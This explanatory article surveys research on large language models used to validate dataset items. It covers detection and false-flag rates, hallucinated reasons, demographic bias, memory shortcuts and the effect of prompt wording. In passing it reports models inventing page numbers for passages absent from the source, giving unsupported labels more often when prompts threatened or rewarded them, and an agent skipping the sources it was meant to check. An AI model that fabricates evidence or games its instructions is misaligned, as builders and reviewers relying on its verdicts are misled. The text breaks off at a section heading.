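# Large language models as validators of dataset quality: hallucination, demographic bias and human review of flagged items

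## What an LLM validator does and how its errors are counted

An LLM validator is a large language model that a dataset builder asks to decide whether an item in a dataset, or the label on that item, is acceptable. Large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to written instructions. Researchers and companies use the datasets to train and test language software. Some of the items come from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and others come from language models. Both sources make mistakes, and checking every item by hand is slow and expensive, so many builders have a model check the items first.

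Researchers call a model that assesses text a "judge". In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe a judge's input as one item, or several to compare, along with the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a result and may add an explanation or suggestions for improvement. A validator is a judge whose result determines, or helps determine, whether an item stays in the dataset.

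### One item through the pipeline

Suppose a builder is collecting short restaurant reviews, each labeled with its sentiment. A crowd worker writes "The soup was cold and nobody came back to our table" and labels it negative. The builder's software sends the validator a prompt containing the sentence, the label and the dataset's criteria: the review must concern a restaurant, make sense, contain no abuse and carry the right label. Some builders add a few examples that people have already marked as good or bad. The validator returns a verdict, often with a sentence of reasons and sometimes with a confidence score. A verdict that the item may be defective is called a flag. The builder can then keep the item, delete it, change its label or send it to a person. Deleting an item because of a flag, without a human decision, is called automatic discard.

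Real pipelines differ mostly in which answers the validator can give and how those answers are used. In *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (2026), the validator marks each mention of a dataset in a research paper "keep" or "remove" and gives a reason, and the pipeline needs no further human supervision. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), each item pairs an English sentence with a first-order logic formula that should mean the same thing. The validator answers yes, no or "?", and proposes a corrected formula where it can. The "?" is for cases where the validator is uncertain or the sentence has more than one defensible reading, because a yes or no would force it to treat an ambiguous item as right or wrong. Human reviewers then start with the items most likely to be wrong.

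Both of these pipelines check labels in the broad sense, meaning that the validator takes the text as given and assesses what somebody attached to it. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, show how a validator can use a confidence score to do this. They gave each example to four models, under four differently worded prompts, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each possible label. They averaged these probabilities, then used the label with the highest average as the prediction and that average as the confidence. They flagged an example only if the prediction contradicted the original label and the confidence passed a threshold. For test data, they recommend that experts re-examine the flagged examples. For training data, they also tried deleting those examples or switching their labels automatically.

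Checking a text's quality or safety is a different task because the text itself is in doubt. *SDARE-Bench* (2026), a set of model-written conversations for testing how LLMs handle stigma, deleted any item that at least one of five safety models flagged. This removed 46 two-person and 21 group conversations. A language model then rated the quality of the rest. Deleting every flagged item catches more harmful text than using a single model would, but it also removes harmless text whenever any of the five flags it by mistake.

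Builders also screen contributors, and a mistaken flag can leave a worker unpaid and remove everything they wrote from the dataset. Much of this screening relies on behaviour. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* describes flags for copying and pasting or switching tabs during free-text questions. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), an annotation study that treated copying the displayed text as a sign of AI use, 38% of the people who started were flagged at the screening stage. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that an LLM prompted to judge whether an answer came from an LLM was close to guessing. They did better by considering all of a respondent's answers together, for instance how much their lengths varied. Where workers only tick boxes there is no prose to inspect, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in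 *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, score each worker by how far their answers agree with other workers' answers beyond what an LLM's own answers would predict.

### Why builders turned to LLMs

Low price first drew researchers to LLM annotation. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers, using the same instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. It counted a label as correct if it matched the one on which two trained annotators had agreed. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average and cost less than $0.003 a label, roughly a thirtieth of the price. That model is now outdated, and the result was always narrower in scope than its reputation suggests. ChatGPT's accuracy in judging whether a text was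 relevant ranged from 59% to 83% depending on the sample, and the study tested labelling from scratch, which is a different skill from finding the few bad labels in a mostly good dataset. Many researchers nonetheless took up the idea. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviews 93 papers on LLM annotation, of which a large fraction recommend it without rigorous validation of the model and only eight argue against it.

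Crowd workers had also started using LLMs. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those had noticed LLM use in their data. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed it. The evidence was mostly circumstantial. Of the 44 who noticed LLM use, 28 cited an AI-like writing style and 28 cited suspiciously fast completion. Only nine had workers who admitted it, and five had used an automated detector.

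Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected the problem and 31 took precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. Of the ten who expected it and did nothing, five did not know what to do. Twenty-five excluded suspect answers, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis and six left them in with no special treatment (respondents could give more than one answer). Seventeen rejected submissions. The respondents were volunteers, and researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to reply, so the 44 in 100 who noticed something are weak evidence of how many workers do it.

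Direct estimates of how many crowd workers use LLMs vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and suspected LLM use in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though they couldn't confirm any individual case. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found likely machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool. The source of the workers seems to matter most. If LLM use is common in that source, a dataset builder who pays a second worker to check the first may get an LLM's judgment for the price of a human's.

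### Counting errors

A validator can err by flagging a sound item or by passing a defective one, and a four-cell table counts these errors separately. The numbers here come from Tang and Qu (2026), *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. Each item is a pair of Quebec French sentences that differ in one respect, with one sentence labeled acceptable. Twelve native speakers judged each pair. A pair counts as defective here if no more than half of them chose the sentence labeled acceptable, and as sound otherwise. The validator, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated every sentence from 1 to 5 and flagged a pair if the sentence labeled acceptable did not score higher than the other.

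| | Defective (112 pairs) | Sound (1,581 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (426)** | 85 caught | 341 false flags |
| **Passed (1,267)** | 27 misses | 1,240 rightly passed |

The detection rate is the share of defective items that the validator flags, here 85 of 112, or 76%. The false-flag rate is the share of sound items that it flags, 341 of 1,581, or 22%. Flag precision is the share of flagged items that are defective, 85 of 426, or 20%. A miss is a defective item that passes. In each case, "defective" means defective by the best human judgement available. Tang and Qu warn that a pair whose label the judges reject may only reflect dialect or a borderline case.

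Flag precision is low here because defects are rare. If *p* is the share of defective items, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-flag rate, flag precision equals *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If half the pairs in the dataset were defective, the same validator's flag precision would be 78%. Rarity also makes overall accuracy misleading. The validator in the table gave the right verdict on 78% of pairs, while a validator that never flagged anything would be right on 93%. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with LLM-written feedback on students' code. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so accuracy stayed high even though most validators accepted most of the invalid feedback.

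Papers use other names for these rates, and what a name means can depend on which class the paper treats as positive. Tang and Qu treat the defective pair as positive, so their recall is the detection rate and their precision is flag precision. Jain and colleagues treat "valid" as positive, so their true negative rate is the detection rate, their true positive rate is 100% minus the false-flag rate, and a validator's false positive is a miss. They also use "precision" for the share of a model's feedback that is valid, which is unrelated to flags.

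A detection rate means little without the false-flag rate, because a builder can usually raise detection by accepting more false flags. Wang and colleagues' respondent-level method caught 27.7% of AI submissions when allowed to flag 5% of genuine respondents, and 15.5% when allowed to flag 1%.

### Hallucination and demographic bias

A hallucination is a statement or label by the validator that the item does not support, whether or not it is true. If the validator flags the soup review because "the reviewer insults the waiter", that reason is a hallucination, since the review contains no insult and mentions no waiter. A claim that the restaurant had closed for good the year before would also be a hallucination, even if true, because nothing in the review supports it. Software can catch some hallucinations. In *Auto-Features* (2026), an LLM linked phrases in car listings to a fixed list of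 features. Software checked whether each link was on the list and whether the phrase occurred in the text, and caught 3 invented links in 10,928 records. A reason written in free prose can't be checked this way. Chehbouni and colleagues found that studies of judges' explanations had looked at whether the explanations were coherent or stable, but had not tested whether they reflected how the judge reached its verdict, so a well-written reason is weak evidence that the flag is right.

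Demographic bias in a validator is a tendency to treat text by or about one group differently from comparable text by or about another, most often by flagging it more. Take two reviews: "They always forget the drinks" and "They be forgetting the drinks". The second is in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use, in which "be" marks a habit. Both reviews mean the same thing and meet the criteria. If the validator regularly passes reviews like the first and flags reviews like the second as "unclear", the dataset loses reviews in that dialect even though no one decided to exclude them. Two texts like these, which have the same content but differ in a single cue such as dialect or a name, form a matched pair. A higher flag rate for one group's text does not by itself establish bias, because that group's text may contain more defects. *Toward Robust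 LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for twelve kinds of bias, including race and gender. Hallucination and demographic bias can also occur in the same verdict, as when a validator calls the second review "aggressive".

### What each kind of study can show

Filling all four cells of the table requires gold labels, which are careful human labels that researchers compare with the validator's verdicts. The results also depend on which items the experts examine. Nahum and colleagues had experts re-examine the examples where the models contradicted the original label, and counted the original label as correct everywhere else. This design measures flag precision well, and it showed that more than two thirds of the contradicted labels were errors where the models' confidence exceeded 95%. The design cannot give a full detection rate, because the experts never saw errors that the models shared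 with the original annotators.

In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one cue in a text and leaves the rest alone. If the verdict changes, the cue is responsible, but the experiment does not measure how often such cues appear in real data. Researchers can also observe a filter in use and count what it removed from a real collection and whose text that was. Without gold labels, however, they cannot tell the false flags from the defects it caught.

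In case reports, teams describe how they checked their own datasets, how many items the validator flagged and what the reviewers decided. A team that reviews only flagged items can measure the precision of the flags but learns nothing about the errors the validator missed.

Calculation means working out the consequences of rates that others have measured. For example, a perfect reviewer who examined all 426 flagged pairs in the Quebec French data would restore the 341 sound ones but never see the 27 flawed pairs that the validator missed. The arithmetic is fairly reliable, but rates from one validator and dataset may not hold for another.

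## Tests of validators against expert-checked answers

Experts checked all the feedback on students' code that Jain and colleagues collected, including the comments that every validator passed, so all of a validator's errors can be identified. Six LLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek V2.5, commented on each of 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. The experts marked every comment valid or invalid, and labelling the output of five of the six models took about 200 hours. Of nearly 6,000 comments, 453 (about 7.5%) were invalid. Most of these gave wrong advice, and 91 referred to code that did not exist in the student's program.

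Fourteen LLMs then served as validators: the six that had written the comments and eight others, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each validator received the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version, the test results and the comments. Most validators accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the highest detection rate (53.5%) but also the highest false-flag rate (16.2%). All fourteen validators missed the same 26% of the invalid comments (a figure caption in the paper gives 29%), and all fourteen flagged only 2% of them.

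The validators also returned unusable verdicts 9.7% of the time. Some misquoted the comment they were assessing, so software could not match the verdict to it, and some invented labels such as "partially valid". Approximate text matching and similar repairs cut the unusable share to 3.5%. Builders need a rule for these cases, because treating a missing verdict as a pass adds missed errors and treating it as a flag adds false flags.

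### Voting and statistical correction

Combining the validators by majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, which is unsurprising when most validators miss most of the defects. Jain and colleagues raised the detection rate to 30.9%, with a false-flag rate of 4.5%, by using a veto that flagged a comment if at least four of the fourteen validators flagged it. They chose this threshold using the expert labels, so someone building a different dataset would need some gold labels to choose their own.

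Lowering the threshold further, even to a one-vote veto, could catch at most 74% of the invalid comments, because no validator flagged the rest. A one-vote veto could also flag up to 42% of the valid comments, because all fourteen validators agreed on only 58% of them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which pools the flags from repeated readings of the same code, always reports the pooled false-flag rate alongside the pooled detection rate.

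Jain and colleagues also used regression to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid, correcting for the validators' error rates. With expert labels for five of the six models, the largest error in estimating the sixth was 1.2 percentage points, but with no expert labels it was 15.8 points. This is a good way to estimate how many defects a dataset contains, but it doesn't show a builder which items to send to a reviewer.

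### The same rates applied to 1,000 items

The table below is for a validator that checks 1,000 items, 75 of which are defective. The first column uses an assumed detection rate of 25% and an assumed false-flag rate of 4%; most of the fourteen validators fell below both figures. The other columns use the rates that Jain and colleagues measured for the four-vote veto and for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | 25% detection, 4% false flags | Four-vote veto | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
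|---|---|---|---|
| Defective items flagged | 19 | 23 | 40 |
| Sound items flagged | 37 | 42 | 150 |
| Defective items missed | 56 | 52 | 35 |
| Flag precision | 34% | 36% | 21% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 91% | 82% |

The validator in the first column judges about 91% of items correctly, but two thirds of its flags are false and it misses three quarters of the defects. Passing every item would give an accuracy of 92.5%. Deleting everything this validator flagged would remove 37 sound items and reduce the share of defective items only from 7.5% to 6.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest accuracy of the three, but a builder who can pay people to read 190 flagged items would probably prefer it because it finds twice as many defects.

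In the two logic datasets that Brunello and colleagues checked, about 42% of the items contained errors. If a validator with the rates in the first column checked a dataset with that share of errors, 82% of the items it flagged would contain errors.

A small test with few defects may not distinguish a useful judge from one that passes everything. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an LLM judge gave the right verdict on 96% of 50 citations, only six of which involved fabrication. Calling every citation real would have scored 88%, and the difference of four citations could easily be chance. The researchers therefore ran a second test on 150 citations, with a larger share of fabrications. Adding defects gives a better estimate of the detection rate, but the builder must then recalculate flag precision for the share of defects in the real dataset.

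### Validators that flag too much

Some validators flag correct items as wrong. Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, wrote 90 queries for an invented film database, planted errors in 75 and left 15 correct. They asked five models to explain each query and flag any errors. DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged 7 of the 15 correct queries (47%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 5 (33%) and o1-preview flagged 1 (7%). OpenAI's o3-mini and the DeepSeek reasoning model accessed through DeepSeek's own service flagged none.

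Fifteen correct queries are too few to rank the models by false-flag rate. None of the differences was statistically significant, and a model with no false flags in 15 queries could still wrongly flag up to about 20% of correct queries overall. But the results suggest that a high false-flag rate does not necessarily come with better detection. DeepSeek-R1 70B had the most false flags and the lowest detection rate, 68%, while the DeepSeek model with no false flags caught 89% of the planted errors.

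Over-flagging was more severe in an audit of mathematics benchmarks written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem in English. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) asked LLMs whether each of six kinds of error was present in each of 92 problems with known labels, making 552 checks in all. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Flash, each with and without extended reasoning.

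Detection rates ran from 80% to 91%, but only 20% to 30% of flags were correct. Calculating from the published figures, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning flagged roughly 70% of the sound cases, and Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning flagged roughly 35%. Extended reasoning raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points for both models but by only one point for Gemini Flash. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using LLMs as a first screen, with human experts deciding which flags are right. Some of the false flags may still be useful, since a flag that caught a real error but put it in the wrong category would also have counted as false.

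LLMs were more successful at filtering warnings from conventional checking software. On 55 labelled warnings, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a precision of 89%. Much of the improvement probably came from the warnings themselves, because 42 of the 55 were real and keeping all 55 would have given a precision of 76%.

Other tests may overstate false flags because their gold labels are incomplete. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tried to induce one particular false claim in answers that were supposed to follow a set of source passages, then tested judges on those answers. A flag on an answer that avoided the claim looked like a false alarm. People reviewed 25 such cases and found no actual false alarms. In 22 cases the answer contained some other error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. Labels inherited from existing datasets can also be wrong. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), an automated checker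 for Lean translations accepted three items that one dataset had labelled incorrect. After expert review, the researchers considered two of them correct.

### Why some validators are lenient and others strict

A validator's performance may depend partly on whether the prompt asks it to confirm that an item is acceptable or to search for faults. Jain and colleagues presented the comments as a teaching assistant's work but warned that they might be invalid, and their worked example began with a valid comment. Pusch and colleagues asked for errors and named two kinds to look for. These studies also used different tasks and models, so experiments that change only the prompt provide better evidence.

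*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on correct and faulty versions of the same programs. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. On 164 programming tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs with the first prompt, 59% with the second and 73% with the third. Compared with the first prompt, the third produced 77 more false flags and caught four more faulty programs. The effect was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral Small raised slightly fewer false flags with the second prompt than with the first. Anyone who adds a request for explanations to a validator's prompt, perhaps to help human reviewers, should therefore measure the rates of false flags and missed faults again.

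A better prompt can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) tested whether models could find flaws in code that simulates a trading strategy on past prices. With an open-ended prompt, DeepSeek caught 73% of the flawed submissions and flagged 94% of the clean ones. With a closed prompt, it caught every flawed submission and flagged 21% of the clean ones. With a prompt that allowed that a submission might be clean, it again caught every flawed one and flagged none of the 48 clean ones. But GPT-4o mini still flagged 38 of those 48 with the same prompt, so wording alone cannot explain the false flags. The Lean prompts told the models to answer yes only for a clear, concrete error, and most of the models' flags were still false.

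Telling the model that a defect exists is particularly risky. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), auditing models given a prompt that wrongly asserted a defect agreed with it in 62% or 83% of clean cases, depending on which models had done the earlier work. With a neutral prompt, they reported no defects in nearly 8,000 clean cases where the earlier models had raised no alarm. But when an earlier model had raised a false alarm, they repeated it in 35% or 75% of cases, even with the neutral prompt. A second validator is therefore a poor independent check if it sees the first one's flag.

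Validators' results also depend on the form of answer they are asked for. Tang and Qu asked three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, to choose the more natural sentence in each of 348 English pairs. The models caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label most human judges did not support, compared with 47% for a single human judge. When they rated each sentence separately, they caught 38% to 52% but flagged many more sound pairs. When choosing between sentences, the models still agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Their agreement was high because they rarely disagreed with the original labels, including most of the bad ones.

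Task difficulty seems to affect false flags more predictably than misses. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that LLMs were better at recognising correct answers to easier problems, but difficulty did not reliably predict how well they detected errors. Detection depended more on which model had produced the answer, because stronger models made errors that were harder to spot. Builders who generate their data with stronger models may therefore have fewer defects but detect a smaller share of them.

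Models also differ when they assess the same material. On the Russian-language benchmark *RUMBA* (2026), the judge POLLUX was too strict in 64% of its relevant errors, while DeepSeek-R1 was too lenient in 77% of its own. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges accepted a wrong answer in 60% to 65% of their errors. These shares depend partly on how many wrong answers a test contains, so they are weaker evidence than separate rates for each type of error.

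Even an active search for faults may bring no benefit if the reviewer rejects the wrong answers. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that models reviewing their own answers had the highest detection rate of any arrangement tested, but they rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct and did not significantly improve accuracy. Using a different model as the reviewer can add false flags caused by gaps in that model's knowledge. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), about 9% of the second model's false flags appeared to come from gaps in its training data, and in most of these the model claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. The percentage is approximate because the researchers sorted the flags by keyword without validating the sorting. Still, anyone building a dataset that covers recent events or products should expect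 some flags of this kind.

### Results from newer models

Newer models do not all err in the same direction. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (October 2026) had three Claude models audit a software project's rules for AI coding agents, looking for statements that no longer matched the project. The project contained 47 such statements. On average, a single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 50% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 found 41% and Claude Haiku 5.5 found 26%. The nine audits produced eight false alarms in total, and at least 93% of the flags in each were correct. All nine missed the same 12 statements, about a quarter of the total and about the same share as the fourteen older validators missed in the student-code test.

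The three models were much better at finding errors that the researcher had planted, with average detection rates of 65% for Haiku, 80% for Sonnet and 83% for Opus. This result comes from one project, but it is a reason to discount high detection rates from tests with artificial errors, such as the 68% to 89% in the database-query study.

*RTLReviewBench* (November 2026) found the reverse pattern in reviews of hardware designs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 each flagged more than 96% of the faulty designs, but LLM reviewers also routinely rejected correct ones. Haiku 5.5 was tested in both studies, and its detection rate was low in the other one. A builder therefore can't assume that a model lenient on one dataset will be lenient on the next.

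### What an average over the test set hides

An overall rate can combine very different rates for different kinds of defect. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys and caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries that researchers had added, but only 10% to 15% of the correct entries they had removed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found similar variation in false flags. When AI systems reviewed clean copies of scientific papers, fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were clearly false. But among the leading systems' flags about mathematics, 30% were clearly false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

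A validator's false flags can also fall mainly on harder items, so that deleting the flagged items makes a test easier. Tang and Qu had ten other language models attempt their English and Quebec French sentence pairs. Among the pairs that people supported, the ten models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged in the rating task than on those it passed. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference. They found the same pattern in Dutch, with smaller effects.

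Averages can also hide demographic differences. If 100 of the 925 sound items in the 1,000-item example are in African American English, and 13 of the 37 false flags fall on them, the false-flag rate is 13% for that dialect and 3% for everything else, while the overall rate is still 4%. The detection rate for the dialect would be even harder to judge, because at a defect rate of 7.5%, a group of about 108 items would contain only eight defective ones. Catching one more or one fewer would change the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

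An overall error rate also doesn't show why a validator makes mistakes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* distinguishes between errors caused by limited knowledge or reasoning and biases, in which an irrelevant cue changes the verdict. The student-code, database and Lean tests can't show whether dialect or names bias a validator, because programs and formulas contain few such cues. To find out whether a validator treats groups equally, a builder has to measure its error rates for each group, with enough sound and defective items from each to make the comparison meaningful.

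## Experiments on judgements the text does not support

A validator's judgement can be factually true but wrong for the item because the text does not support it. Suppose a dataset's instructions ask for the occupation that a text states or implies, and the text includes a famous actor's name but nothing about the person's work. The correct label is "cannot determine", even though "actor" is true. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) therefore assess whether the text supports a label separately from whether the label is true of the famous person.

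| | True of the famous person | Not true of the famous person |
|---|---|---|
| **The text supports the label** | Valid and accurate | Valid, although the text is mistaken or concerns someone else with the same name |
| **The text does not support the label** | Invalid but true: a "memory shortcut" | Invalid and false: a fabrication |

Both cells in the bottom row are hallucinations. The memory shortcut is harder to catch because the model has filled a gap in the text with a fact from its training, and anyone who looks the fact up will find it correct.

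### Famous names in texts about ordinary people

Wang and Song started with the 1,000 people whose English Wikipedia articles had the most views in the year to October 2026, then dropped five entries that weren't individual people. They gave each of the remaining 995 up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and an unrelated invented name matched on region and gender. The famous name and its controls appeared in identical texts, so any difference in the labels had to come from the name.

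Some texts contradicted the facts about the famous person, either outright ("a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg, Canada") or through clues such as a birth year. Others left the facts out and said only, for example, that someone had joined a choir. The models were prompted to label occupation, age bracket, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to answer "cannot determine" otherwise.

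Wang and Song tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on 121,594 prompts each in late October 2026. The models recognised 93% to 99% of the famous people, but under these instructions none of them chose the remembered fact when the text contradicted it.

When the text did not state a person's occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine". When the text used a famous person's name, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in that person's occupation 17.0% of the time, age bracket 14.9% of the time and country 6.8% of the time. It never gave these answers for invented names. Sharing only a first name or surname with a celebrity had no effect. The occupation error was most common for people who attract steady attention (30.7%) and least common for those with a single month of fame (7.3%).

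All three models, however, often inferred gender from the names of both famous and invented people, despite instructions to abstain.

This experiment tested labelling, not validation. But a validator that behaved like Luna would probably accept the label "entertainment" on a text about Sheryl Crow's vegetable garden, and it might flag the correct label, "cannot determine", as a mistake.

A model that avoids the error in its labels can still make it in its scores. Wang and Song also asked the models to rate job applicants for leadership from 1 to 10, based only on a note about the applicant's hobbies. A famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from a baseline of 1.08, and Luna's by 0.22 points, though Luna's increase was not statistically significant when they repeated the test on held-out figures. Claude gave nearly everyone a 5. Builders who ask a validator for a quality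 score should therefore test its scores separately from its labels.

### Threats and rewards in the instructions

Wang and Song then added one sentence to the labelling prompt. A warning that experts would check the labels and that the project would remove inaccurate annotators raised Luna's rate of unsupported occupations from 17.0% to 25.7%. An offer of a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine" raised the rate to 29.3%. Telling the model to work fast added about three percentage points. The rates for Claude and Gemini barely changed.

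The effect of the bonus is unsurprising, since it rewards the wrong answer. The threat is more concerning because it looks like an ordinary request for care, and many builders might write something similar. Wang and Song's explanation is that Luna's remembered facts are almost always true, so supplying them satisfies a request for "accuracy" if the model interprets the word as truth. They recommend defining accuracy in the prompt as faithfulness to the text, and not penalising "cannot determine".

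### Why checks against outside facts miss the error

Of the 359 labels that Luna gave to famous people without any support in the text, 354 (98.6%) matched Wikidata, a public database of facts. A builder who checked the labels against such a database would conclude that Luna was nearly perfect. Human checkers who recognise the name may make the same mistake. A random sample will seldom include short, uninformative texts about celebrities, so to find the error, a builder has to add them to the test set and count "cannot determine" as the right answer.

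Testing how often a model guesses at factual questions would not reveal the error either, because that measures what the model knows, not whether it keeps to a given text. Luna's 354 true labels would have counted as knowledge.

### What a reminder and name masking fix

Two changes eliminated Luna's memory shortcuts for occupation, age and country. One was a reminder that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. The other, name masking, replaced each name with a placeholder. With either change, all three models remained at least 99% accurate on those three fields when the text contained the facts.

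In texts that indicated gender through pronouns, the reminder lowered Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, partly because Luna abstained more often. Masking names raised gender accuracy to 100% for all three models, since the pronouns were then the only evidence left. It would also hide any racial associations that a name carries. But masking requires software that finds names reliably, and it is no use when the task is to identify the person or when researchers need the information in the name. Wang and Song's texts were only a sentence or two long. In a more detailed text, the remaining facts might identify a famous person even without the name.

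A builder can also run the validator on masked and unmasked versions of the same items and compare the verdicts. This doubles the number of queries, but a sample is enough to show whether names affect the verdicts. In Wang and Song's data, the verdicts differed on 12.5% of items for Luna and 1.6% for Gemini. Using the masked verdict wherever they differed raised Luna's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%.

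### Judges that overrule the answer key

Other experiments have found that judges rely on memorised knowledge even when the text they are given contradicts it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that follows the instructions should accept a candidate that matches the wrong reference.

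Many judges did not follow the reference answer when it was replaced with a wrong one. When the replacement was a random answer of the same type, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 96.0% to 36.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 98.5% to 49.8% for GPT-4o. The drop was especially severe for candidate answers that matched the new reference, which judges wrongly rejected. The judges' memorised knowledge seems to be the cause, because the drop almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues chose a wrong reference that the judge itself treated as correct. Worked examples, more detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning prompts did not solve the problem.

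The results differ from Wang and Song's partly because the models were different. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost far less than the ordinary version. The material probably matters too. Random replacements were often absurd, such as naming someone who had never played football as the best goalkeeper. Plausible wrong answers generally caused smaller drops, and it is plausible that a plumber would share a singer's name.

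*Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o in a check of 50 examples, and suggested that stronger models might be worse. GPT-5's results are evidence against that. Older or smaller validators are still likely to produce false flags if a dataset contains answers that are deliberately counterfactual or that have changed since the model was trained.

### Planted errors and invented page numbers

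A validator can also invent evidence for its verdict. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test from a scoping review, which is a broad survey of the literature on a topic. A researcher had copied details and passages from 119 documents about health and spatial planning into a spreadsheet. In autumn 2024 the team asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the entries for ten of these documents against the originals. They then planted 39 errors and asked again, with a prompt that put more emphasis on careful comparison, and Claude caught two of the errors.

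| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 0 of 7 |
| Passages under the wrong heading | 0 of 8 |
| Passages from a different document | 0 of 10 |
| Random text | 1 of 4 |

Claude reported that the misplaced passages were correct and cited page numbers for them. It also cited specific pages for two of the three random passages it accepted. A passage from a different document, unlike one under the wrong heading, appears nowhere in the document being checked, so any page number cited for it had to be false.

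Claude had also invented defects in the first check, before the team planted any errors. It listed 38 passages that it thought the researcher should add. Eight were useful. Four were not from the document: two came from other documents and two from the spreadsheet Claude was checking.

The 5% detection rate is a poor guide to current models. The study tested one model, now old, on ten documents, using deliberately simple prompts and giving it five documents at a time. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two other models on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when instructed to verify the content. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, GPT-5.5 with a long, detailed prompt caught 61% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers.

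Checking a claim against its source remains harder. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 caught only 18% of the planted citation errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 58% in machine learning. The researchers think that models know the machine-learning literature better and could catch more of the errors there from general knowledge, so some of the correct verdicts probably came from memory. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers but, according to its logs, never did. A system that had to read every cited paper caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 53% in machine learning.

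A builder should therefore put the source in the prompt instead of just making it available. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that giving a judge the source raised its detection rate by 32 percentage points, while adding only a reference answer to the output gave no improvement.

### Why an invented reason is worse than a wrong verdict

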